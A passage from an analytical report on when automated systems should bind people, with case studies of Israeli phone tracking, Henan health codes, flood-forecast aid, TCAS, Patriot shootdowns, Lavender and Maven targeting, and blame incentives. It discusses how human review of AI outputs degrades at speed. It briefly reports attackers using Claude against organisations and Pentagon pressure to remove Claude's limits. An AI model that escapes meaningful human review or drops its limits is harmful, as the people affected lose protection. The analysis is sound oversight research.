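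These estimates are probably too low, because they assume that everyone who didn't appeal was correctly identified. If those people had been wrongly flagged as often as those who appealed, the error rate would be 54%. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the true rate should lie between the estimates and 54%. By February 2021 more than half of recipients were appealing and the ministry was accepting about two thirds of the appeals, so by its own assessment at least a third of the messages were mistaken. All Israel News reported that one of the judges put the number of people wrongly quarantined at almost 400,000. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) says that typical mistakes involved neighbours on different floors of the same building, whom the system recorded as close contacts.

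The State Comptroller found that only about 3.5% of the contacts Shin Bet identified later tested positive. The rest weren't necessarily misidentified, because most people who spend 15 minutes near a patient don't catch the virus. A more useful comparison is with the contacts patients named to interviewers, of whom about 24% tested positive. Some of that gap must come from relatives, whom patients readily name and who are the most likely to be infected. After adjusting for relatives and duplicates, the ministry put the positive rate for Shin Bet's contacts at 7.3% in the second round of tracking.

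The system did find infected people quickly. Of the contacts the agency identified, 17,719 tested positive, and it located almost 30% of known patients. Interviewers typically started 3 to 7 hours after a positive test and needed another 4 to 12 hours, and patients forgot people or refused to talk. In the summer of 2020, when the ministry had only about 1,000 interviewers, there was a reasonable case for also using phone data.

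It weakened as the months passed. The government tripled the number of interviewers and began vaccinating, and the share of patients whom the tracking found dropped to 9% in January 2021. The law seemed to provide for this. The government could declare the tracking necessary for at most 21 days at a time, it had to consider alternatives, and the ministry could ask for help only when new cases had exceeded 200 on that day or the day before. Passing 200 didn't require anyone to use the system, so this trigger was safer than the Italian or German one. But the government issued twelve declarations in a row. In October 2020 the Privacy Protection Authority, part of the justice ministry, advised ending the blanket tracking and considering it only for patients who wouldn't cooperate with interviewers. Ministers rejected the advice and kept renewing the declaration every three weeks.

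Courts and parliament eventually stopped the tracking, in stages. The government began it under emergency regulations, but in April 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that it needed a statute to continue. The authority lapsed in June when infections fell and resumed on 1 July. Later that month, parliament passed a six-month statute and deliberately left out any option to extend it. But parliament dissolved in December because it had not passed a budget, and a general rule that keeps expiring laws in force through elections moved the end date from January to July 2021.

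On 1 March 2021, six of the seven judges ruled against blanket use. They did not strike down the statute, but they found that the government had never set measurable criteria for renewing its declarations and that the health ministry had described the system's benefits inconsistently across its documents. From 14 March, the government could use the tracking only for patients who refused to cooperate. Parliament then discontinued it, according to *Israeli High Court Orders Gov't to Minimize Cellular Network-Based Tracking* (Ravia and Hammer, 2021). Ynet reported that about a year after his report, the Comptroller criticised a government plan to bring the tracking back.

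Shin Bet's role was limited to identifying people, and the July statute barred it from enforcing quarantine. Early in the pandemic, the police used phone locations to enforce it. They made about 500 random checks a day and arrested 203 people with the help of the data, according to Engadget's *Israel halts phone tracking for COVID-19 quarantine*. A parliamentary committee stopped the police tracking after one member argued that it added little, since officers were already visiting people at home.

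### Red codes in Henan

In China, a phone app showed each user a coloured health code that determined whether they could enter public places and use public services. Red was for people with the virus and their close contacts, according to Sixth Tone. A guard at a station only needed to look at the colour, so the code served as both the order and much of its enforcement.

In June 2022, people who couldn't withdraw their money from four rural banks in Henan province were travelling to its capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. Several told reporters that their COVID app codes turned red when they scanned in at the city's main railway station, according to *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022). They had no infection and no infected contacts that they knew of, but they could no longer move about freely.

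Investigators from the local Communist Party's discipline body found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes, 446 of them after scanning codes posted at particular sites. Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reported that two senior officials in the city's pandemic command had decided to turn the codes red and had told three others to do it. The authorities punished all five. Three weeks later, more depositors found that their codes had turned red. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reported that many said the colour changed back as soon as they called the city's hotline. These quick reversals suggest that infection was not the reason, though the cause could have been a technical fault.

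In June, officials overruled software that hadn't misjudged anyone, so the ability to override a system protects people only if they can trust whoever has it. Detaining 1,317 people by ordinary means takes a large police operation, and some of the officers might ask what the people had done. Here five officials were enough, because staff at every entrance already obeyed the colour and couldn't know why it had changed. O'Keefe's worry that software lets a leader manage without many willing helpers therefore applies even to a fairly simple database, as long as enough entrances rely on it.

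The Party imposed the punishments itself, after the story had spread, and no court stopped the practice. The codes lost most of their force in December 2022, when the national government abandoned its zero-Covid policy and ended health-code checks in most public places.

### Aid released on a flood forecast

The best argument for automatic triggers is that people often decide too late. Evidence of a disaster builds gradually, each day's delay seems harmless, and interested parties have time to lobby. Conte made this argument for Italy's zones, and it has some merit, because a virus keeps spreading while governors negotiate. Humanitarian aid has the same problem. Donors usually release most of their money after a flood, when families have already sold their animals or gone into debt.

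In 2020 the United Nations tested a system in Bangladesh that released aid money based on flood forecasts. Aid agencies, the government and the UN's emergency fund agreed beforehand on the trigger, how much each agency would receive and what it would do with the money. According to the Center for Global Development, the trigger had two stages. A forecast ten days before a severe flood started preparations, and another five days before the peak released the money. One forecast came from GloFAS, an international system, and the other from the Bangladeshi government's forecasting centre, so a fault in one model was less likely to release the money by itself.

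The trigger went off on 4 July, and the fund allocated the money within four hours, its fastest allocation ever, according to *Anticipatory Action Pilot 2020 Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*. More than 220,000 people received help before the water reached life-threatening levels. As part of this aid, the World Food Programme sent more than 23,000 very poor households 4,500 taka each, enough for about two weeks of food. *The importance of being early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found that these households lost fewer assets and that the cash improved their welfare during the flood and three months later.

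The comparison was with similar households that received no money, so it shows that cash before a flood helps, but not that an automatic trigger did better than an official approving the same payment that morning would have. The argument for the trigger is that officials rarely approve payments that quickly, and the pilot gives this some support. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh* credits the speed to approvals that everyone had completed in advance, which made the release "almost automatic". It also found that choosing recipients on this scale, which the trigger left to people, takes time.

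Three conditions made automation reasonable here. First, the trigger could only release an agreed sum for agreed purposes in the five districts covered by *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action. Pilot 2020 Monsoon floods in Bangladesh*. Second, the designers had a fair idea of how often it would be wrong, because analysts from the Centre for Humanitarian Data had checked both forecasting models against records of flooding since 1987. Third, a mistake would do little lasting harm. A false alarm would leave the fund with less money for the next emergency, and the agencies couldn't easily take the cash back, but they wouldn't need to because it would leave poor families a little better off.

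A separate Bangladesh Red Crescent scheme explicitly accepted this risk. It paid out when GloFAS gave at least a 50% probability of a one-in-ten-year flood, according to Anticipation Hub's *Does cash assistance make a difference before floods*. If such forecasts are accurate, nearly half of the payments made right at that threshold will precede no flood of that size. That error rate is acceptable for a grant of about $53, but in closure orders it would mean shutting a great many businesses unnecessarily.

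The pandemic systems met these conditions less well. Italy could reopen Lombardy's shops after a week but couldn't restore the trade they had lost. Germany's brake had a firm end date and a simple numerical trigger, but it covered everyone in a district. Israel's tracking was narrow because it picked out individuals, but the government learned its error rate mainly from people it had already confined, and it couldn't undo their two weeks of confinement. China's codes had no effective limit on scope once an official was willing to misuse them.

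A government can get much of the speed without these drawbacks by choosing carefully which actions are automatic. Italy could have automatically sent extra testing teams and paid shops an advance on compensation the day Rt passed 1.25, and required the minister to consult the region's hospitals and decide on closures within 48 hours. In the invented town, a forecast of five metres could automatically open a school as a shelter and send buses to the low district. If the gauge turned out to be faulty, the town would only have paid for some fuel and an evening's wages.

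## Decisions that come too fast for human approval

Some emergencies leave only seconds to act, whereas Italy's health officials had a week to check each region's figures and Germany's curfew gave residents two days' notice. In seconds, even a well-trained, sceptical person can't examine a recommendation before acting on it, so the procedure's designers have to decide what happens if the responsible person says nothing.

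### From approval to veto

The time a person has to decide is the time until the harm occurs, minus the time needed to detect the danger and carry out the response. Suppose a town has a road underpass that floods when a small dam overflows. The water takes five minutes to reach the underpass, a sensor needs 30 seconds to confirm the overflow, and a barrier needs a minute to close. That leaves the duty officer three and a half minutes. If she needs two minutes to check the camera and decide, the town can require her approval before the barrier moves.

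If the water arrives in three minutes, she has only 90 seconds to decide. The town could still ask for her approval, but she would have to give it without checking whether the software was right, and drivers could drown if she were on the phone. It would be sensible to let the barrier close unless she cancels, which turns her approval into a veto. If the water arrives in 100 seconds, she has ten seconds to cancel, which is enough only if she is already watching the screen. If it arrives in 90 seconds or less, the barrier has to close by itself. The town could make all these changes without trusting the software any more than before.

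A large number of recommendations can have the same effect as a deadline, as it did for the mayor with six threatened districts. Unlike the speed of the water, the number of recommendations a system produces is something people choose. The experiments with countdowns found only a modest increase in reliance, but they always gave people some time to answer.

### Why pilots must follow TCAS

The strongest argument for giving a machine binding authority comes from aviation. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on an airliner queries the transponders of other aircraft, normally within about 14 nautical miles. If one comes too close, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory so that the crew can look for it. It then issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", between 15 and 35 seconds before the projected closest approach. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate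 so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote and doesn't learn, so it is better evidence about giving machines authority than about today's AI.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing freighter with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), a single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and his direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach him by phone.

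| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both aircraft |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio |
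| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew continued to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed their TCAS instruction and also descended. The planes collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

The controller's instruction came too late to keep the required distance, but it might still have prevented the collision. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. TCAS would probably also have prevented the collision if both crews had followed its advice. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. A rule about which to follow was therefore valuable regardless of which gave better advice.

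The rule change responded to an earlier near-collision as well as to Überlingen. In January 2001, two wide-bodied airliners nearly collided over Japan after a controller's instruction conflicted with TCAS and one crew manoeuvred against its advisory. Only chance saved the 677 people on board, according to SKYbrary, an aviation safety website. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter from the UN's aviation agency, cited both events and urged governments to ensure crews followed a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction. Training guidance from 1997 already included this rule, but other rules were less clear, and the Tupolev's operations manual gave controllers the highest priority in avoiding collisions. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes the clearer procedures that the agency's council then approved for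 2003.

ICAO reasoned that controllers may not know that an advisory exists. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after receiving it, and the controller didn't notice the message because another aircraft called at the same time. If the crew had needed his approval, there would have been 36 seconds for two radio messages and his decision. His first instruction to the Tupolev took almost eight seconds to say.

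Pilots also have less room for judgement than with an ordinary warning. A pilot who ignores an advisory reduces the other aircraft's protection too, because the other unit has already chosen a manoeuvre to complement the one the pilot was advised to make. According to the *ACAS Safety Letter*, a bulletin for aviation staff, the risk of collision falls by a factor of 25 if both aircraft have the equipment and both crews follow its advisories.

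TCAS has very limited authority. It advises only on vertical movement, and it issues no resolution advisories within about 1,000 feet of the ground. Terrain warnings take precedence over it. Under guidance from the airline association IATA, the crew must return to the level the controller last assigned as soon as TCAS announces that the aircraft is clear of the conflict. Controllers therefore regain authority within a minute or so, without asking for it.

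Pilots have sometimes given TCAS more authority than it has. *ACAS Bulletin 22* describes crews who ignored controllers and manoeuvred after only a traffic advisory, or after seeing another aircraft on the display. The bulletin states that the controller's instructions are binding until a resolution advisory appears. The display doesn't show direction accurately enough to justify a turn, so pilots who rely on TCAS for everything are misusing it.

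### Objections to the rule

Peter Ladkin, a professor who studied the accident, argued in FlightGlobal that regulators shouldn't force pilots to follow algorithms that nobody had adequately analysed. He said TCAS fails in some conflicts among three or more aircraft. The Tupolev's crew may have thought they were in such a conflict, because the controller told them about traffic on their right when the Boeing was on their left. Ladkin also asked why TCAS hadn't reversed its advisories when the Tupolev kept descending.

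Ladkin was right to worry about reversals. The version of TCAS involved over Japan couldn't reverse its advisories in that situation. According to SKYbrary, version 7.1, which Europe now requires, can reverse them in similar cases. Pilots were thus required to follow the software before engineers had fixed a known weakness in it. But Ladkin's objection doesn't show that the controller would have been a better authority, since the controller had given the wrong direction and didn't know what the Boeing was doing.

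The rule has also been much less binding in practice than on paper. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to check whether crews flew their advisories correctly. *What's Going On Up There?*, their summary of the work, reports that crews followed only 38% of advisories over nine million flight hours. IFATCA, which represents controllers, highlights the finding that 34% of the responses went in the opposite direction. Compliance was markedly higher when the researchers checked 12 seconds after the advisory, but nearly a third of crews were still not flying it correctly.

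Spanish police kept 95% of the risk scores from a system that was only supposed to advise them, while pilots correctly followed 38% of instructions they had a duty to obey. Whether people are legally obliged to follow a system is therefore a poor measure of its authority in practice. The pilots probably weren't rejecting the advice on its merits, since these advisories are rare and a surprised crew has to make an unfamiliar manoeuvre within seconds. FlightGlobal reported that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation that published the study, said it couldn't directly determine whether the incorrect responses made flying less safe.

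Airbus went further and let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. According to 50skyshades' *Risks From In-Flight Pilot Error Persist*, the company equipped its A380 and A350 this way partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* presents the function as a way to address poor compliance. The crew no longer carry out the decision, but they can still veto it by disconnecting the autopilot.

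Regulators have kept the rule. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists TCAS version 7.1 and the newer ACAS X family as the systems that meet Europe's current requirement.

### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft

The US Army's Patriot missile batteries also had to respond within seconds or minutes, but a wrong decision could have much worse consequences. A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them, and can fire interceptors with an operator's approval or automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a battery shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

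The British board of inquiry found that the battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The classification criteria were too broad, and the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly wasn't working. The operators had about a minute to decide. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training covered generic threats but not false alarms. The board thought that if the operators had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

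A person did approve that shot, but had little to go on apart from the classification. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the sky. An operator in that position has even less to go on than the mayor with her flood display, because the operator can't call anyone and might be killed if she delays.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the Iraq war. It found that the batteries' operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. The task force considered this suitable for defence against heavy missile attacks, but the war involved few enemy missiles and many friendly flights. It wanted operators to have more involvement and control, which required changes to the software, displays and training.

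The number of friendly flights matters because even a rare error becomes likely if a system has enough chances to make it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that batteries encounter ten enemy missiles and 40,000 friendly aircraft, and mistake one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile. They will produce four false alarms for every ten real missiles. In a war with 1,000 enemy missiles and the same 40,000 friendly flights, the same software would produce four false alarms for every 1,000 real missiles, and an operator would have good reason to fire at once. The same level of automation could therefore be right for one war and wrong for another.

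If more human control is required, some real missiles will get through while operators check. Patriot did intercept Iraqi missiles in 2003. With TCAS, however, a false alarm usually causes a brief climb and some discomfort for passengers, so regulators could accept many false alarms to prevent one collision.

### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024, the magazines *+972* and *Local Call* reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the report, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists early in the war after checking a sample and finding that the system was right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm it was a man.

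The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it wasn't a list of people the army could attack. The army said analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it met the requirements of international law.

In both accounts a person approved the target, but the accounts differ on what that person did. If the officers are right, the required check was reduced to a signature, and 20 seconds would be too short to detect most of the errors in a system that was wrong one time in ten. If the army is right, Lavender was one source among several. Logs of the analysts' work would largely settle which account is right, but the army hasn't released them.

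*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared Lavender with five other AI systems, including American number-plate readers and a Chinese policing platform. It found that human oversight achieves nothing if users don't carry it out. This supports the officers' general point, but the study relies on public information about secretive systems, so it can't independently confirm what happened in Gaza.

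The reported urgency was partly the army's choice. Analysts do have limited time to check some targets, because a militant may leave a house before they finish. But the army faced no deadline that required it to work through tens of thousands of names at the pace the officers described.

### Maven and the 5,000 targets

The United States uses a more capable system, Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes software that combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around each possible target. Another algorithm ranks the aircraft or weapons available to strike it, and a user can order the strike from the same screen. Unlike TCAS and the basic Patriot software, Maven also includes current AI in the form of large language models, which help analysts to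 find patterns and propose courses of action.

People still have to validate the AI's labels and order the strikes. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Tech Policy Press' interview with the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that every US combatant command uses Maven and that it supported operations against Iran in 2026. CSIS says Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war.

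Asia Times reported a larger figure that has spread widely, saying that Maven's output rose from fewer than 100 targets a day to more than 5,000 during the Iran war. It attributed this to an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who spoke to Wired. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day* identifies the Wired article as an excerpt from Manson's book *Project Maven*. According to CSIS, an anonymous agency official says in the book that language models made targeting five times as fast, in addition to a tenfold increase from image recognition.

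The claim therefore rests on one agency's unnamed officials, and it seems to describe capacity. Manson was already discussing the published book in March 2026, during the war, in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), so her figure can hardly be a count of strikes in that war. Hvylya writes of forces "hitting" these targets, but a target can be identified and prepared for attack without being hit. The 1,000 targets of the first day are the better figure for actual strikes.

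Even if 5,000 a day is only a capacity, it leaves little time for review. The table shows how much work different amounts of checking would take, assuming each reviewer works an eight-hour shift without a break.

| Review of each target | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 6 hours, 1 person | 28 hours, 3 to 4 people |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours, 4 people | 167 hours, 21 people |
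| 10 minutes | 167 hours, 21 people | 833 hours, 104 people |

The US military could easily find the 104 people needed for human review at this speed, but part of Maven's appeal is that it reduces staffing. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If a 20-person cell had to handle 5,000 targets in a day, with each person working eight hours, it would have less than two minutes of one person's time for each target.

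CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without reducing their quality. The best support for this comes from Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led the project. He recalled that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time getting data and 3% analysing it. Suppose a target once took 100 minutes, three of them for analysis. Software could cut the total to ten minutes, a tenfold gain, without shortening the analysis. But with the same number of people, a fiftyfold rise from 100 targets a day to 5,000 would leave two minutes per target, so the analysis would have to be shortened.

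Cukor's percentages are rough, and the number of users has grown from 20,000 in May 2025, as reported in Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), to about 80,000 now, as estimated by CSIS. Planners can review fixed targets such as air bases months before a war, so 1,000 strikes in a day don't prove that anyone rushed the reviews. The risk of rushed review is greater for targets that the system finds during the fighting, but the public figures don't separate these from the rest.

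### The waiver for urgent military need

US policy on autonomous weapons is in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. Senior officials must normally review such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it.

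Some weapons that operators supervise are exempt from the senior review, including those that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to approve each response. A Patriot battery fits this description fairly well. For other weapons, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but a legal review is still required.

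The military may really need a weapon urgently, for example if an enemy introduces a new drone that existing defences can't stop. But in the senior review, officials check whether tests have shown that the weapon will work as intended in realistic conditions. Emergencies are when a weapon is most likely to meet conditions its designers didn't foresee, as Patriot did in 2003. A waiver that expired after a few months would let the military respond quickly and still require officials to look at the evidence.

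Maven probably isn't subject to the senior review, because a person selects the target and orders the strike. The directive's definition depends on whether an operator intervenes and sets no minimum time for doing so. Two minutes of analysis and a 20-second glance would both count as intervention, much as any human involvement takes VioGén outside Spain's rules on automated decisions. Pressure on AI companies to relax their own limits on military use could therefore matter as much as the directive.

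### Automated cyber defence

An intruder may copy files from a company's network or lock its computers within minutes, often at night, so security software has for years been able to isolate a machine or disable an account without waiting for an analyst. Attackers can also automate, and faster attacks give defenders a good reason to act without approval. Asia Times mentions a 2025 campaign in which, according to the AI company Anthropic, attackers probably backed by the Chinese state used its model Claude against about 30 organisations with little human intervention.

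It is unclear how far defenders widened this authority during 2026. Each organisation sets these permissions privately, so even a large shift could be hard for outsiders to see. A security manager can change one setting, without a law or a public debate, so that the system acts unless a human vetoes it instead of waiting for approval.

If a security system isolates one laptop by mistake, the owner loses a morning. Disconnecting a hospital's patient records is much more serious, so a hospital might sensibly let the system isolate laptops automatically but require a doctor's agreement before it disconnects the records. Mistakes can also spread quickly. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The crash didn't result from an AI system's decision, but it shows how much damage trusted defensive software can do before anyone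 can stop it.

### Why TCAS is different

TCAS has the narrow task of working out whether aircraft are about to collide and which should climb, using altitudes that their instruments report. Intercepting a missile is also a fairly narrow task, but the Patriot software had to distinguish missiles from friendly aircraft, and failed. Deciding whether to bomb a house requires judging who is inside, whether they are legitimate targets and how many civilians may die. No instrument measures these things, and the last requires a moral judgement as well as a calculation.

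Feedback on TCAS is quick and fairly complete. Within a minute everyone knows whether the aircraft missed each other, and radar recordings allow researchers to study ordinary flights as well as accidents. After an air strike, evidence of who was in the building may be under rubble in enemy territory, and the attacking force often investigates its own strike. A targeting system could therefore repeat the same error many times before its operators learned of it.

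Regulators also had evidence about errors before they told pilots to obey TCAS. Aviation authorities in the United States, Japan and Europe had evaluated the system in operation and found early on that pilots' training was deficient. Ladkin was right that this evidence was incomplete, but much of it was public, so he could criticise it. Bateman and Manson say key details of the AI used in the Iran war are largely hidden from the public, so outsiders can't criticise the evidence on Maven in the same way.

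Finally, nobody is trying to deceive TCAS. The other crew also wants to avoid a collision, and its transponder reports its altitude for that purpose. An enemy in war can use decoys or hide among civilians, and an intruder in a network can try to provoke the defending software into shutting down the systems it protects. In these settings, tests against past tricks are a poor guide to the future error rate.

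## Political pressure for stronger action

Pilots must obey TCAS because they have no time to consult anyone. Officials with hours or days to decide may still want a system's advice to be binding, because ignoring a correct warning can hurt them far more than acting on a false alarm.

### The cost of ignoring a warning

Suppose the town's software gives a 10% chance of a flood that would cost the public 100, and that an evacuation would cost 20 and prevent the whole loss. Waiting costs the public 10 on average, so evacuating isn't worthwhile.

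The mayor's losses are different. If she ignores the warning and the flood comes, she loses 100, perhaps because an inquiry ends her career. If she evacuates and the river stays low, she loses only 2, because residents complain for a week.

| The mayor's choice | Average loss to the public | Average loss to the mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 20 | 1.8 |
| Wait | 10 | 10 |

She evacuates, because she prefers to do so whenever the chance of a flood is above about 2%, although the public would want her to only if it were above 20%. Across a hundred such warnings, she would spend 2,000 of the public's money to avoid a total of 1,000 in losses from ten floods. She could do this without any automation bias, since she understands the forecast perfectly and knows that the river will probably stay low.

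This explains only why she follows the advice. A second motive, avoiding blame, might make her want it to be binding. If an ordinance required the evacuation, residents angry about a wasted night might blame the council or the software instead of her, and her average loss might fall from 1.8 to 0.9. She would lose the freedom to refuse the advice, but she was going to follow it anyway.

A binding rule could also protect the mayor when she waits. Suppose the ordinance set the evacuation threshold at 20%, and a mayor who waited as it required would lose only 10 if the flood came. At a 10% chance of flooding, her average loss from waiting would be 1, and the town would avoid a needless evacuation. So a binding threshold can make decisions better or worse, depending on who chooses it. Councillors who fear the same inquiry as the mayor may well choose a threshold closer to 2%.

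The incentive can also reverse. If hospitals and shopkeepers could raise the mayor's penalty for a needless evacuation from 2 to 15, her expected penalty after a 10% warning would be 13.5 if she evacuated and 10 if she waited. She would then have a reason to stress that the software is only advisory.

### Does the software take the blame?

Legal scholars have worried that judges will follow risk scores to protect themselves from blame. Surden described a judge who frees a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant then commits a crime, critics can point to the score, so the judge would be safer following it. Albright found some support for this in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from the risk software made a lenient bail decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases. She suggested that judges expect less blame for a bad outcome if they followed the recommendation.

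The public may not respond as they hope. In survey experiments in 2021, about 2,800 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk. The judge decided alone in some versions, and in others followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge.

Judges who followed the algorithm got about 9 points more blame, on a 100-point scale, than judges who decided alone. Judges who overruled it got about 6 points more. Blame did not differ significantly between following and overruling, or between an algorithm and a probation officer. The effects were small and didn't change how likely people were to vote for the judge. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment in 2022 with 1,423 people, the differences were in the same direction but could have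 been due to chance.

Agreeing with the software therefore did not protect the judge from blame. Many respondents seem to have felt that a judge who followed it had failed to do the job. The researchers estimate that this feeling accounted for about two thirds of the extra blame for agreeing, though they caution that such estimates are fragile. People with the most trust in experts blamed a judge who overruled the software about a third more than people with the least trust did.

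These results count against the idea that merely consulting an algorithm deflects blame, but they leave much of the mayor's position untested. Every version ended with a released man killing someone, so nobody rated a judge who had jailed a harmless person. The experiments therefore can't show whether people punish an ignored warning fifty times as heavily as a needless precaution. The judge was also always free to reject the advice. Respondents might be more forgiving of an official legally required to follow it, and the second motive depends on that.

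Officials also act on the blame they expect, even if that expectation is wrong. If Albright's explanation is right, Kentucky's judges may have been following the software to avoid blame, even though doing so wouldn't have protected them.

Organisations trying to shift blame can apparently call the same kind of tool decisive or advisory, depending on which description draws less criticism. During the pandemic, some decision-makers answered complaints about who received vaccines first by pointing to a "complex algorithm". OneZero's *Black-Box Algorithms Shouldn’t Decide Who Gets a Vaccine* called this moral outsourcing, because people had designed the formula badly. When patients accused the American insurer UnitedHealth of letting software called nH Predict deny them care, the company replied that the software was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision.

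### Britain's app alerts in July 2021

British ministers had to choose between those descriptions in public. In England, people whom the Test and Trace service identified as contacts of a Covid patient had to isolate by law, and failing to do so without a reasonable excuse was a crime. The NHS Covid-19 app also told people to isolate if their phone had been near an infected user's phone. According to the Bingham Centre's *The Contact Tracing Self-Isolation Regime in England*, an app alert created no legal duty, and using the app was voluntary. The app matched Bluetooth records against fixed risk rules, so this case is evidence mainly about politicians, not AI.

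The distinction between advice and law was easy to miss. The government strongly advised people to obey the alerts, and the Bingham Centre criticised it for consistently presenting this guidance as if it were law. The government's workplace guidance, quoted in Irwin Mitchell's *Employers guide to the NHS test and trace app*, was that a worker who received an alert "should not attend the workplace". The law firm also said that most employers were asking staff to report alerts unless they already worked from home. A worker whose manager sent her home after an alert had no more choice than one with a legal duty to stay there.

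In July the government was lifting restrictions after 16 months, while infections were rising. An industry spokesperson told the Morning Advertiser, the pub trade's newspaper, that up to a fifth of the sector's staff were isolating at any one time (*Downing Street contradicts minister on app alerts*, 2021). The industry wanted the government to let people who tested negative return to work.

Two ministers then stressed that the alerts were only advice. Lord Grimstone, the investment minister, wrote to a large employer that the app was an "advisory tool" and that people were under no "legal duty" to isolate. Paul Scully, the small business minister, said on the radio that the app let people make "informed decisions" and that isolating was "obviously up to individuals and employers", City A.M.'s *Government scales back isolation advice as ‘pingdemic’ hits businesses* reported. Scully had already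 made the point in a call with hospitality firms, according to PoliticsHome.

The prime minister's office contradicted them the same day. It said it was "crucial" for people to isolate when Test and Trace or the app told them to, and that businesses shouldn't encourage staff to break isolation. The Independent's *Pingdemic* explained readers' legal rights.

Both messages were defensible, since the ministers had described the law correctly and the prime minister's office had described what would slow the virus. But together they left a waiter with an alert on his phone to choose between his employer's rota and the government's advice. The ministers' version also made the waiter or his manager, rather than the government, responsible for the decision, whether he went to work and infected people or stayed at home and the pub closed.

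The government then reduced the number of people affected. In August it changed the app so that, for infected users without symptoms, it looked for contacts in the two days before the test instead of five. From 16 August, contacts in England who were under 18 or fully vaccinated no longer had to isolate and were advised to take a PCR test instead, according to Liverpool BID Company's *Updated self-isolation advice and the NHS COVID-19 app*. The second change applied to contacts found by human tracers as well as those alerted by the app, so it narrowed both the legal duty to isolate and the app's advice.

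The government wanted people to obey the alerts and could have extended an existing law to make them binding, but it never did, probably for practical reasons. The app was designed to keep the authorities from learning who had received an alert, so the police couldn't have checked whether those people were at home. Anyone could also delete the app or switch off Bluetooth, and the threat of fines would have encouraged people to do so. With Israel's phone tracking, the authorities knew who had been alerted, and people couldn't avoid being tracked by deleting an app or switching off Bluetooth.

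Politics probably mattered too. British businesses, like the employers who resisted India's app, bore a visible cost and had ministers' attention. In the worked example's terms, they had raised the cost of needless action well above 2.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Officials can also press an AI system's supplier to remove the system's limits. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, pressed Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to do so.

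The dispute began before 2026. According to an Anthropic court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, and that September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses".

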